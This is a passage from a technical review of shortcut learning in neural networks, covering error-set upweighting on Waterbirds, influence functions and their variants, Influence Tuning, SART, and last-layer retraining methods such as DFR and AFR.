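On Waterbirds, the error set includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where standard training does worst, but this group makes up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is there, which is enough to reconstruct the set approximately. The last column counts each photograph in the error set 100 times.

| Group | Training photographs | In the error set | After upweighting |
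|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 135 | 14,400 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 3,900 |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues think the first model misclassifies them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training photographs. Removing these photographs from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Using the true group labels to upweight all the conflicting examples and nothing else gave only 75.9%. These results fit Idrissi and colleagues' finding that balancing the classes accounts for much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy.

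Upweighting also weakens the shortcut. A rule based only on the background classifies about 95% of the original training photographs correctly, but only about 61% of the upweighted set.

Within each group, it hardly matters which photographs the first model gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues replaced every photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The error set seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, which makes it a crude substitute for group labels.

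*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tries to separate the difficulty of the bird from that of the background. It argues that any single score based on the loss mostly reflects the shortcut, so an ordinary-looking bird can count as "harder" than an unusual one because of what is behind it. The method first trains a model to exaggerate the shortcut, by giving more weight after each pass to the examples with the lowest loss. It then freezes this model and adds its log-probabilities to a second model's outputs. Where the background already gives the right answer, the combined prediction has little error left, so the second model learns mainly from the other photographs. The first model's accumulated loss on a photograph gives a score for the background, and the second model's gives a score for the bird. Standard training on 10% of the Waterbirds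 photographs, chosen with these scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points.

### Tuning still needs group labels

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them on a separate validation set to choose its settings. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, and Learning from Failure's fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker weight decay, which let a model memorise the exceptions.

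Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern on average across the four datasets. When settings were chosen without group labels, Just Train Twice lost 19.7 points and standard training lost 15.6. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

A small number of background labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation photographs, although it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. The harder requirement is that someone must already suspect that the model relies on the background before they would label it. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which needs only the ordinary class labels and worked surprisingly well in their comparison.

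### When errors are a poor guide

Just Train Twice never identifies the right answers that rest on a shortcut. If the first model recognises a gull over the sea by the water, that image keeps a weight of 1, the same as an image of a gull it recognises by the bill. The method only gives more weight to counterexamples, so the data must contain some and the first model must get them wrong. Learning from Failure reduces the weight of the first image, but it does the same to any example that its biased network fits easily, whatever the reason.

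Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built a case with no counterexamples at all. They selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been scanned from the front and every healthy patient from the back. A network trained on them reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 97.9% on a validation set with the same pattern. On test images that reversed the pattern, it scored 39.6%. An error set from this network would be empty, and stopping earlier would not put any counterexamples into it. (Methods that train several models to disagree with one another address this case.)

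Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that conflicting examples exist, but one of their results suggests that errors can sometimes help without them. They trained on photographs of actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions elsewhere. Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. They attribute the gain to the greater weight on hard examples, some of which may have shown less of the typical place.

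The first model's early errors also fail to single out counterexamples if it learns the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this in experiments with features that can be learned piece by piece, and they report that methods relying on early errors can fail completely. They report better results for retraining only a network's last layer on data with balanced groups.

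#### Mislabelled and ambiguous examples

A model's prediction can also count as an error because the label is wrong. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves to an earlier finding that networks learn randomly labelled examples late. Networks also learn conflicting examples late, so the two are hard to tell apart. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, 48 photographs would be mislabelled, about as many as the 49 waterbirds on land in the error set. A first model that had not yet memorised the wrong labels would misclassify most of these photographs, adding them to the error set, and the final model would then train on each one 100 times per pass.

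Generalised cross-entropy comes from research on noisy labels. It gives less weight to examples whose labels the model rates as improbable, so that the model doesn't learn the mistakes. Learning from Failure uses it to set conflicting examples aside, then gives those examples, along with any mislabelled ones, more weight when training the second network.

Ambiguous examples dilute the error set in a similar way. On MultiNLI, the worst group makes up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data, so nearly all of the upweighted examples come from other groups. The gain of 4.7 points over standard training was the smallest of the four datasets.

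#### Recomputing the error set

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set as the final model trained, adding its new mistakes and dropping the examples it had learned. This lowered worst-group accuracy only when the updates were frequent. The fixed set gave 86.7%, compared with 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes, 72.1% at every 20, 86.8% at every 30 and 88.6% at every 50.

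They do not explain why. One plausible explanation is that conflicting examples leave the set once the final model has learned them, so they lose their extra weight before the model has learned to rely on the bird. CVaR DRO, which chooses its examples again at every step, behaves similarly. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the chosen examples varied between 1% and 10%, and the method at times trained on as little as 20% of the group. But this explanation does not account for why updating the set every 20 passes was worse than updating it every 10.

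### Downweighting what looks too easy

It is also possible to go after the suspicious successes directly. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very simple network can classify an image, it has probably used a shortcut, and a larger network should learn less from that image. They train the simple network first and then multiply the larger network's loss on each image by

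*w* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability the simple network gives the correct label. This weight is the size of the simple network's residual. An image that the simple network has mastered therefore has little effect on the larger network too, even if the larger network has not learned it yet.

They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In 30% of the training images they added a mark that gave away the class, either a short red or blue line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise. The simple network had one layer of four filters followed by a classification layer. Using its weights, they could tell marked images from unmarked ones with about 91% accuracy. With a large network's weights, accuracy was only 70%, the same as calling every image unmarked.

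After ordinary training, the large network did very well on test images with the usual marks and poorly when the marks were swapped between the classes. With the simple network's weights, its accuracy was similarly high with the usual marks, swapped marks or no marks. The training data contained no images with the wrong mark, so an error set could not have included any counterexamples. The method needed unmarked images, which made up 70% of the data. Waterbirds would give it far fewer useful images, because every photograph has a background and 95% of the backgrounds match the bird.

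The method can also suppress examples that are easy for good reasons. The benefit tended to be smaller for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the simple network had learned some of the real differences between these classes, so the weights suppressed sound examples along with the marked ones. A very simple classifier also scored 90.8% on ordinary grey digits, which have no colour to exploit. The method therefore depends on choosing a network that is just simple enough, and Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees this.

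### Counterexamples against ordinary data

A second model trained on more counterexamples might improve because of the counterexamples or simply because of the extra training. Zhang and colleagues separated the two explanations in an experiment on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on ordinary images, then continued training with a faint square in the corner of every car image. To measure the network's reliance on the square, they added it to 9,000 test images of other things. The network's answer changed for 33.5% of these images, compared with 1.2% before it had seen any squares. The network also recognised only 48.3% of cars without the square.

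They then tried to correct the network with small new sets of labelled images. Half of each set showed ordinary cars, and the other half showed other objects with the square added and their true labels kept. The control sets had the same images and labels but no squares. Both kinds of correction also included the same amount of further training on a larger sample of images. The table shows how far the share of changed answers fell from 33.5%.

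| New images | With counterexamples | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

More images helped only if they included counterexamples. With 50 images, the counterexamples worked better than the control in all five networks, and accuracy on cars without the square rose to 80.5%. About 10% of answers still changed when the square was added, so the networks still relied partly on the shortcut. The same corrections did not noticeably harm networks that had never learned the shortcut.

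In a second experiment, an automated search looked for the highest values of an unknown function, using its own predictions to choose where to measure next. In 19 runs it came to rank a broad, easily found region above a better but narrower one. Ten extra measurements at random locations did not correct the ranking in any of them. A single measurement near the better region corrected it in 13, and five corrected it in all 19.

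In both experiments the researchers already knew the mistake. They had added the square themselves, and they knew which region was better, so they could choose evidence that contradicted the model. Just Train Twice has to find such evidence among the first model's errors, which also include rare classes, ambiguous cases and wrong labels.

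## Tracing predictions back to training examples, 2017 onwards

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a single prediction. They can be applied to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they can point to a shortcut behind a right answer, which an error set can't do because it contains only wrong answers. If a classifier correctly labels a gull over the sea, and the training photographs that contributed most have little in common except water, the classifier is probably relying on the water. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

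### The influence function

Koh and Liang estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example had been missing. Measuring this directly for every training example would take far too long, because each one would require retraining the model. They instead use the finished model to calculate how the loss would change if the training example had slightly more weight.

At the end of training, the pulls from all the examples cancel out and the parameters stay where they are. A little extra weight, ε, on training example *z* adds to its pull, and the parameters move until the other examples balance it. This movement is approximately −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*). Multiplying it by the gradient of the test example gives the change in the test loss. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of *z* on a test example *t* is therefore

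*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇ℓ(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

The terms, from right to left, are:

- ∇ℓ(*z*), the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how strongly that example pulls on each parameter.
- *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves little, the other examples put up little resistance, and a small pull moves the parameters a long way.
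- ∇ℓ(*t*), the gradient of the loss on the test example, which measures how much that movement matters for the prediction in question.

A negative influence *I* means that extra weight on *z* would lower the test loss, so *z* is helpful. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/*n*, which changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*.

### A residual in each gradient

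In a two-class linear model, each gradient is the residual multiplied by the features, so the formula becomes

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −(*pₜ* − *yₜ*)(*p_z* − *y_z*) *xₜ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *x_z*.

It contains one residual for the test example and one for the training example. The table shows the size of their product when the model gives the correct label a probability of 99% or 5%.

| | Training example at 99% | Training example at 5% |
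|---|---|---|
| Test example at 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| Test example at 5% | 0.0095 | 0.90 |

The inverse Hessian partly offsets this effect. When a model fits all its training examples confidently, the loss surface is nearly flat, so the inverse is large. With a single feature of ±1 and 99% probability on every correct label, the influence is about 0.01 instead of 0.0001, which is still close to zero. The offset also doesn't change the relative influence of training examples with the same features. An example with a residual of 0.95 still has 95 times the influence of one with a residual of 0.01.

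The training residual changes the order of the scores for a given prediction. The test residual multiplies them all by the same factor, so it leaves their order unchanged, but it makes them all small when the prediction is confidently correct.

An influence score near zero is usually right for a single photograph. If a training set contains a thousand photographs of gulls over the sea, removing one changes almost nothing. When Koh and Liang dropped the training residual from the influence formula in a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, many images got high scores although their actual influence was close to zero.

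But a model learns a shortcut from many examples together. In the earlier worked example, the 95 aligned photographs matched the pull of the 5 exceptions only because there were 19 times as many. Ranking photographs individually therefore tends to put the exceptions near the top and the photographs from which the model learned the shortcut near the bottom.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how far unusual examples dominate such rankings. They trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of just 51%.

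### Repairs

One repair is to measure influence on the test example's logit instead of its loss. The derivative of the logit contains no residual, so a prediction made with 99% confidence can have influence scores as large as one made with 50%. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a method designed for large models, takes this approach. This removes only the test example's residual. The formula underlying TRAK still multiplies each training example's score by that example's own residual, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives its correct label.

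Barshan and colleagues deal with the training residual. Their method, RelatIF, divides each influence by the size of the parameter change that the training example causes:

*I*(*z*, *t*) / ‖*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*)‖.

In the two-class linear model, the training residual appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio then depends on whether the training example moves the parameters in a direction that matters for this prediction, even if the movement is small. On CIFAR-10, the top-five lists ranked by this ratio contained about 26,430 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 93%.

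The drawback is that RelatIF no longer estimates what would happen if an example were missing. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked training example. Removing the examples ranked highest by RelatIF changed the model about a tenth as much as removing those ranked highest by the ordinary influence function. A high RelatIF score therefore shows that an example pushes the model in a relevant direction, but not that the prediction depends on that example.

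Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the bias against well-fitted examples a "low-loss penalty". To demonstrate it, they trained a network to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 ordinary images plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. When they ranked the training images by influence on the network's predictions for new zeros, the 150 training zeros should have ranked highest, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Dividing by gradient size improved every method, by up to 25 times on a standard measure of ranking quality.

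#### Going back to earlier checkpoints

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, looks at the course of training as well as its end. When the model takes a training step of size η on example *z*, the loss on test example *t* falls by about η∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*t*). TracIn adds up these reductions over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

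TracIn(*z*, *t*) = Σᵢ *ηᵢ* ∇ℓ(*z*; *θᵢ*) · ∇ℓ(*t*; *θᵢ*),

where *θᵢ* are the parameters at checkpoint *i*. A positive score marks a helpful example, and the method needs no Hessian.

Both residuals still appear, but they are large early in training. In the worked example, two aligned photographs each start with a residual of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. Once the shortcut weight has settled, the product is 0.0025. An early checkpoint can therefore show a contribution from an aligned example that has almost vanished by the end of training.

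TracIn also handles near-copies better. Garima and colleagues point out that removing one of several copies may have no effect even if the copies together are influential. In the exact version of their method, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss, so a thousand images of gulls over the sea would share the credit for the fall they produced together.

The exact version is impractical. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that it assumes the model trains on one example at a time, which would be far too slow. The checkpoint version depends on which checkpoints developers use, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that this dependence can reduce its accuracy. Garima and colleagues recommend avoiding the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the end, when the gradients are tiny.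 Their first CIFAR-10 checkpoint came after 30 passes through the data. A network can learn an easy shortcut in its first pass, and a checkpoint that late would probably miss much of that learning.

High-loss examples are also a problem for TracIn. In two demonstrations, Garima and colleagues had to filter out misclassified training examples because these appeared as strong influences on many unrelated predictions.

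### What influence revealed

Koh and Liang's first demonstration compared two models that had learned to tell dogs from fish. Both correctly classified a picture of a clownfish, but for different reasons. One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which here compared images pixel by pixel. The training images that influenced its answer were those with similar pixels, whatever they showed. The other was a neural network. Its most helpful training images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and some pictures of dogs also helped it recognise the fish.

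In another demonstration, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not returned. Only four children remained among about 20,000 patients, and three of them had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The model's weights did little to reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The case suited the method because the prediction was wrong and few examples were responsible.

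#### Word overlap in language inference

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for the lexical overlap shortcut in a BERT model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI examples. They computed how strongly training examples influenced the model's predictions on 30 examples from HANS, the test set built to expose such shortcuts. In one case, BERT correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". But the most influential training examples were pairs with many words in common, such as "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", and had nothing to do with active and passive sentences.

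Han and colleagues plotted each training example's word overlap against its influence and fitted a curve. If the model uses overlap, the most helpful and most harmful examples should both have a lot of it, so the curve should be U-shaped. The coefficient for the bend was 0.00328 for HANS examples that BERT labelled entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled non-entailment. The model seems to respond to overlap even when it does not give the answer that overlap suggests.

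For 50 ordinary MultiNLI examples, the coefficient was only 0.65. This comparison also makes it less likely that a few high-loss examples that top every list explain the result, since they would affect both curves about equally. Han and colleagues write that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that the model used it.

#### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

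In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a shortcut into the training data by putting every bird against a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy. For each of 50 test images, they then took the most influential 1% of the training set (86 images). On average, 91% of these had the spurious background.

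The figure is hard to interpret because Adebayo and colleagues don't report what share of all the training images counted as spurious. If they used the training set from their main experiment, every image with a sky also showed a bird, so a model that had learned only about birds might produce much the same list. They call the result promising and call for considerably more testing.

### Influence Tuning

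Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, use influence to change the model as well as to inspect it. If two training sentences have the same label and differ only in the shortcut, they should have about the same influence on a third sentence with that label. Influence Tuning penalises the model when they don't. It alternates ordinary training with rounds of the following procedure:

1. Choose a training example to serve as the probe.
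2. Choose three to five training examples with the same label and the same shortcut value, and as many with the same label but a different shortcut value.
3. Compute the average influence of each set on the probe.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the two averages.

Han and Tsvetkov measure influence by the cosine between the gradients of the training example and the probe, which removes the size of both gradients. They also tried embedding tuning, a version that takes less compute and uses only the final layer's gradients. Each of these gradients is the residual times the sentence's embedding, which is the network's internal summary of the sentence. The cosine cancels the residuals, so the method compares only the embeddings.

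They tested both versions on BERT. In the first task, TextLen, the model had to tell short sentences from long ones, and a word at the start of each sentence ("Positive" or "Negative") matched the label in 90% of the training data. In the second, MSGS, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the order of "the" and "a" matched the label 99.7% of the time. The correlation was weaker in both test sets. The baseline was adversarial training, which penalises a network if another classifier can recover the shortcut from its embeddings. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

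| Method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence Tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Standard training, shortcut removed from the data | 85.0% | – |

On TextLen, each round of Influence Tuning brought the difference in influence close to zero, but the difference grew again during the ordinary training that followed. It ended at 0.035, compared with 0.093 after standard training alone and 0.019 for a model trained on data without the shortcut.

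Influence Tuning requires a label giving the shortcut value of every example it samples. When only 5% of the training set had these labels, accuracy was still 78.2% on TextLen and 81.7% on MSGS. These averages exclude runs that failed to learn the training set, as up to two in five did.

### Accuracy, cost and the choice of test case

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss has a simple bowl shape around it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the Hessian to make the calculation possible, then compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.86 for a network with only 2,616 parameters.

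Results for larger networks are mixed. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the most helpful influence on a prediction and retrained BERT, its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6 points on average. Removing a random 10% had almost no effect. In a harder test, Park and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether the summed scores of each subset's examples predicted the models' outputs. On image and text classifiers, influence functions did poorly. TRAK matched methods that require training thousands of models, while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

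Adding up influence scores across examples matters because models learn shortcuts from whole groups of examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, influence tends to underestimate how much removing a group changes the loss on that group. In its experiments, the estimated and actual effects still followed a tight curve, so the estimates may rank groups well even when their magnitudes are wrong.

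Computing time has also limited the method. The number of steps needed to invert the Hessian directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid this with an approximation, but Han and colleagues still needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to score 10,000 examples for a single test input, with most of BERT's layers frozen. TRAK saves time by compressing each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and Park and colleagues applied it to a language model with 300 million parameters.

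*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes how to extend TRAK to models that generate text. The extended method treats predicting each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate classification and averages over all of them. The paper mainly finds that training data influences small and large models similarly. If that holds for shortcuts, developers could compute influences on a small model and use them to choose data for a large one.

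Even with faster computation, developers still have to choose which predictions to examine. A developer who picks a correct answer at random must still notice what the influential training examples have in common. Han and colleagues measured word overlap because earlier researchers had already identified it as a shortcut. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method automatically finds suspicious predictions by searching for test examples with unusually many strong influences. They designed it for deliberate attacks that use a few highly influential training examples, whereas a shortcut is usually learned from thousands of examples that each have little influence.

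### Scoring examples against a validation set

A recent method avoids choosing individual test cases by comparing each training example with a whole validation set. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, call it SART, for shortcut-aware reasoning training. It applies to language models that learn from examples with written reasoning followed by an answer, and it computes two numbers for each example. *A* is the cosine between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. *R* is the share of the example's gradient that comes from the answer tokens and not the reasoning. With the settings they used, the score is

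*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5),

and the example's loss gets a weight of *e*^(−3*S*). An example with *A* = 0 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.22.

The cosine makes *A* independent of gradient size, as in RelatIF, but *R* may still depend on it. Once a model can predict the answer confidently from a shortcut, the gradient on the answer tokens shrinks, which lowers *R* when it should be high.

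SART also changes the direction of the gradients, a step called gradient surgery. If *R* is too high, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer tokens. If *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part along the validation gradient. This makes sense when *A* is negative, because that part would raise the validation loss. But when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, SART removes something useful, because that part would lower the validation loss.

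Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks with a small, 3.2-million-parameter model. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. In each task, 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. The table shows how well each method identified the shortcut examples and how accurate the final model was on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are shortcut examples with the share of shortcut examples that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

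| Method | Detection F1 | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 19.4% |
| Filtering out confident predictions | 0.69 | 54.6% |
| SART, reweighting only | 0.85 | 40.1% |
| SART, gradient surgery only | 0.82 | 40.5% |
| SART, complete | 0.64 | 87.9% |

The filter drops every example that the model predicts with more than 90% confidence after brief training. It detected shortcut examples slightly better than the full version of SART, without comparing any gradients. Neither result is impressive, because flagging the entire training set would give an F1 of 0.82 if the shortcut examples are the 70% that follow the shortcut rule.

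Better detection was not associated with better accuracy either, since the complete method had the lowest F1 but produced by far the most accurate model. Cao and colleagues conclude that SART does better because it corrects the gradients of suspicious examples instead of discarding them. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because in their search over settings they report 74.2% accuracy, not 87.9%, for what appear to be the same settings.

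The validation set probably explains part of the gain. All 500 of its examples follow the true rule, and SART computes a new gradient on them every five steps. SART doesn't need labels for which training examples use the shortcut, but it needs validation examples in which the shortcut doesn't reliably predict the correct answer. For Waterbirds, a developer would have to collect photographs in which the background doesn't predict the kind of bird.

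## Was the core feature missing? Retraining the last layer, 2022 to 2025

A network that labels a waterbird in a forest "landbird" may never have learned to recognise the bird, or it may recognise the bird but give the background more weight. To find out which, researchers freeze the network, retrain only its last layer on data where the background is uninformative, and test it again. In 2022 this procedure performed nearly as well as methods that use group labels throughout training, so the network must often have learned the core feature already. In some harder cases, though, researchers found little sign of that feature.

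### Deep feature reweighting

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of numbers (2,048 in the network that most of these studies use). The last layer gives each number a weight, like the two-feature model in the worked example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed replacing only those weights. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

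1. Train a network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep the whole of its smallest group, and cut the other groups at random to the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random cuts, and average the weights.

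The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of standard training and group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. DFR has a slight advantage in the comparison because it trains on validation examples that the other methods use only for choosing settings. But the network can't have learned much about birds from those examples alone. Waterbirds had only about 500 of them, and when Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

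### Birds on a grey background

A second test needs no retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then showed them the test birds on a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
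| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could classify the birds once the backgrounds were removed. This is probably because the logit for a full photograph was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 27%. If a grey background contributes 0, the total is +2 and the probability is 88%.

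Group DRO seems to work mainly by changing this weighting. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared networks before and after retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the score for standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the score for group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method that balanced groups or classes during training beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Early stopping and strong weight decay, which matter so much for Just Train Twice and group DRO, also mostly improved the last layer and did little for the earlier ones.

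### What this means for gradient starvation

In the informal account of gradient starvation, a feature learned early removes the gradient signal and, as *Gradient Starvation* puts it, "prevents any remaining features from being learned". This is too strong for these datasets. The formal definition fits them better because it concerns the trained model's response to a feature. If the earlier layers detect the bird but the last layer gives it little weight, the response is weak and the feature counts as starved.

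The mechanism can also operate in the last layer alone, since that layer is a linear model. Its weights for the bird can grow slowly even when the earlier layers represent the bird clearly. The preference for large margins would have a similar effect on the last layer, so the success of DFR doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

Starvation is easiest to reconcile with a well-learned core feature if the network learned that feature elsewhere. The networks in the DFR table had been trained before they were given the benchmark data, the image networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took such an image network, trained only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds data, and got 88.2%. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the new last layer, the result rose only to 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained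 on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, this extra training raised the result from 94.0% to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning.

Without pretraining, DFR reached 53.9% on Waterbirds, up from 6.9%. Starvation could explain the low accuracy, but so could the small training set, since 4,795 photographs may be too few to learn about birds from scratch.

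CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn the core feature from the biased data itself. With no pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. But gender is a much weaker shortcut in CelebA than it looks. Most blond people in the dataset are women, yet dark-haired women outnumber blond women by about three to one. A network that used only gender would therefore have a high loss on either blond or dark-haired women, and training to reduce that loss would keep pushing it to learn hair colour.

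### The experiment that separates the two

To show that a shortcut kept a network from learning a feature, researchers need a network trained from random weights, a correlation they can vary, and a way to read the core feature out of the frozen layers. They also need a control, because a layer can contain some information about a feature it never learned to detect.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran this experiment on images made of two halves. The top half served as the shortcut and showed a handwritten 0 or 1, digits that are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half determined the label and came in three versions: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, and a car or truck. The control was a network trained on the top halves alone, with a new last layer fitted to the bottom halves.

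When the halves matched 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When they always matched, the original networks misclassified every mismatched image in the worst group, and the results of retraining depended on the core feature. For 7s and 9s, the new last layer reached about 99%, compared with 92.5% for the control, so the network had learned something about the digits that it wasn't using. For clothes and vehicles, it did about as well as the control (92.1% and 61.4%), so there is no sign that those networks had learned anything about the bottom half beyond what they could reuse from the top half.

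The clothes show why the control is necessary. A network that had never trained on coats and dresses did as well as the one that had, so the latter's 92% accuracy doesn't prove that it had learned to recognise them. A five-class test on coloured digits shows the same gradual loss but lacks this control. After retraining, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% when colour matched the class 95% of the time and 77.3% when it always did, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

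So the core feature was mostly present but underweighted when the training data contained counterexamples to the shortcut, even as few as 1%. The core feature could be missing when there were no counterexamples and it was much harder to learn than the shortcut.

### The new last layer needs counterexamples

Retraining the last layer on the original training set works less well than retraining it on held-out data. On CelebA, accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 88.3%. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the blond men out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0%. The network had probably memorised the blond men it trained on, so the features it learned for them did not generalise well to new ones.

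The balance of the held-out set matters too. In 2023, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported that retraining could help a great deal even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this claim by varying the ratio of small to large groups in both stages of training while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining brought significant gains over standard training only when the held-out set was better balanced. They attribute most of the earlier gains to two details. A poor method of balancing the classes had weakened some of the original networks, and the held-out Waterbirds photographs came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

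### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs group labels to build its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaced those labels with the first model's mistakes. Their method, AFR, trains a network on 80% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving each held-out example a weight proportional to

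β *e*^(−γ*p*),

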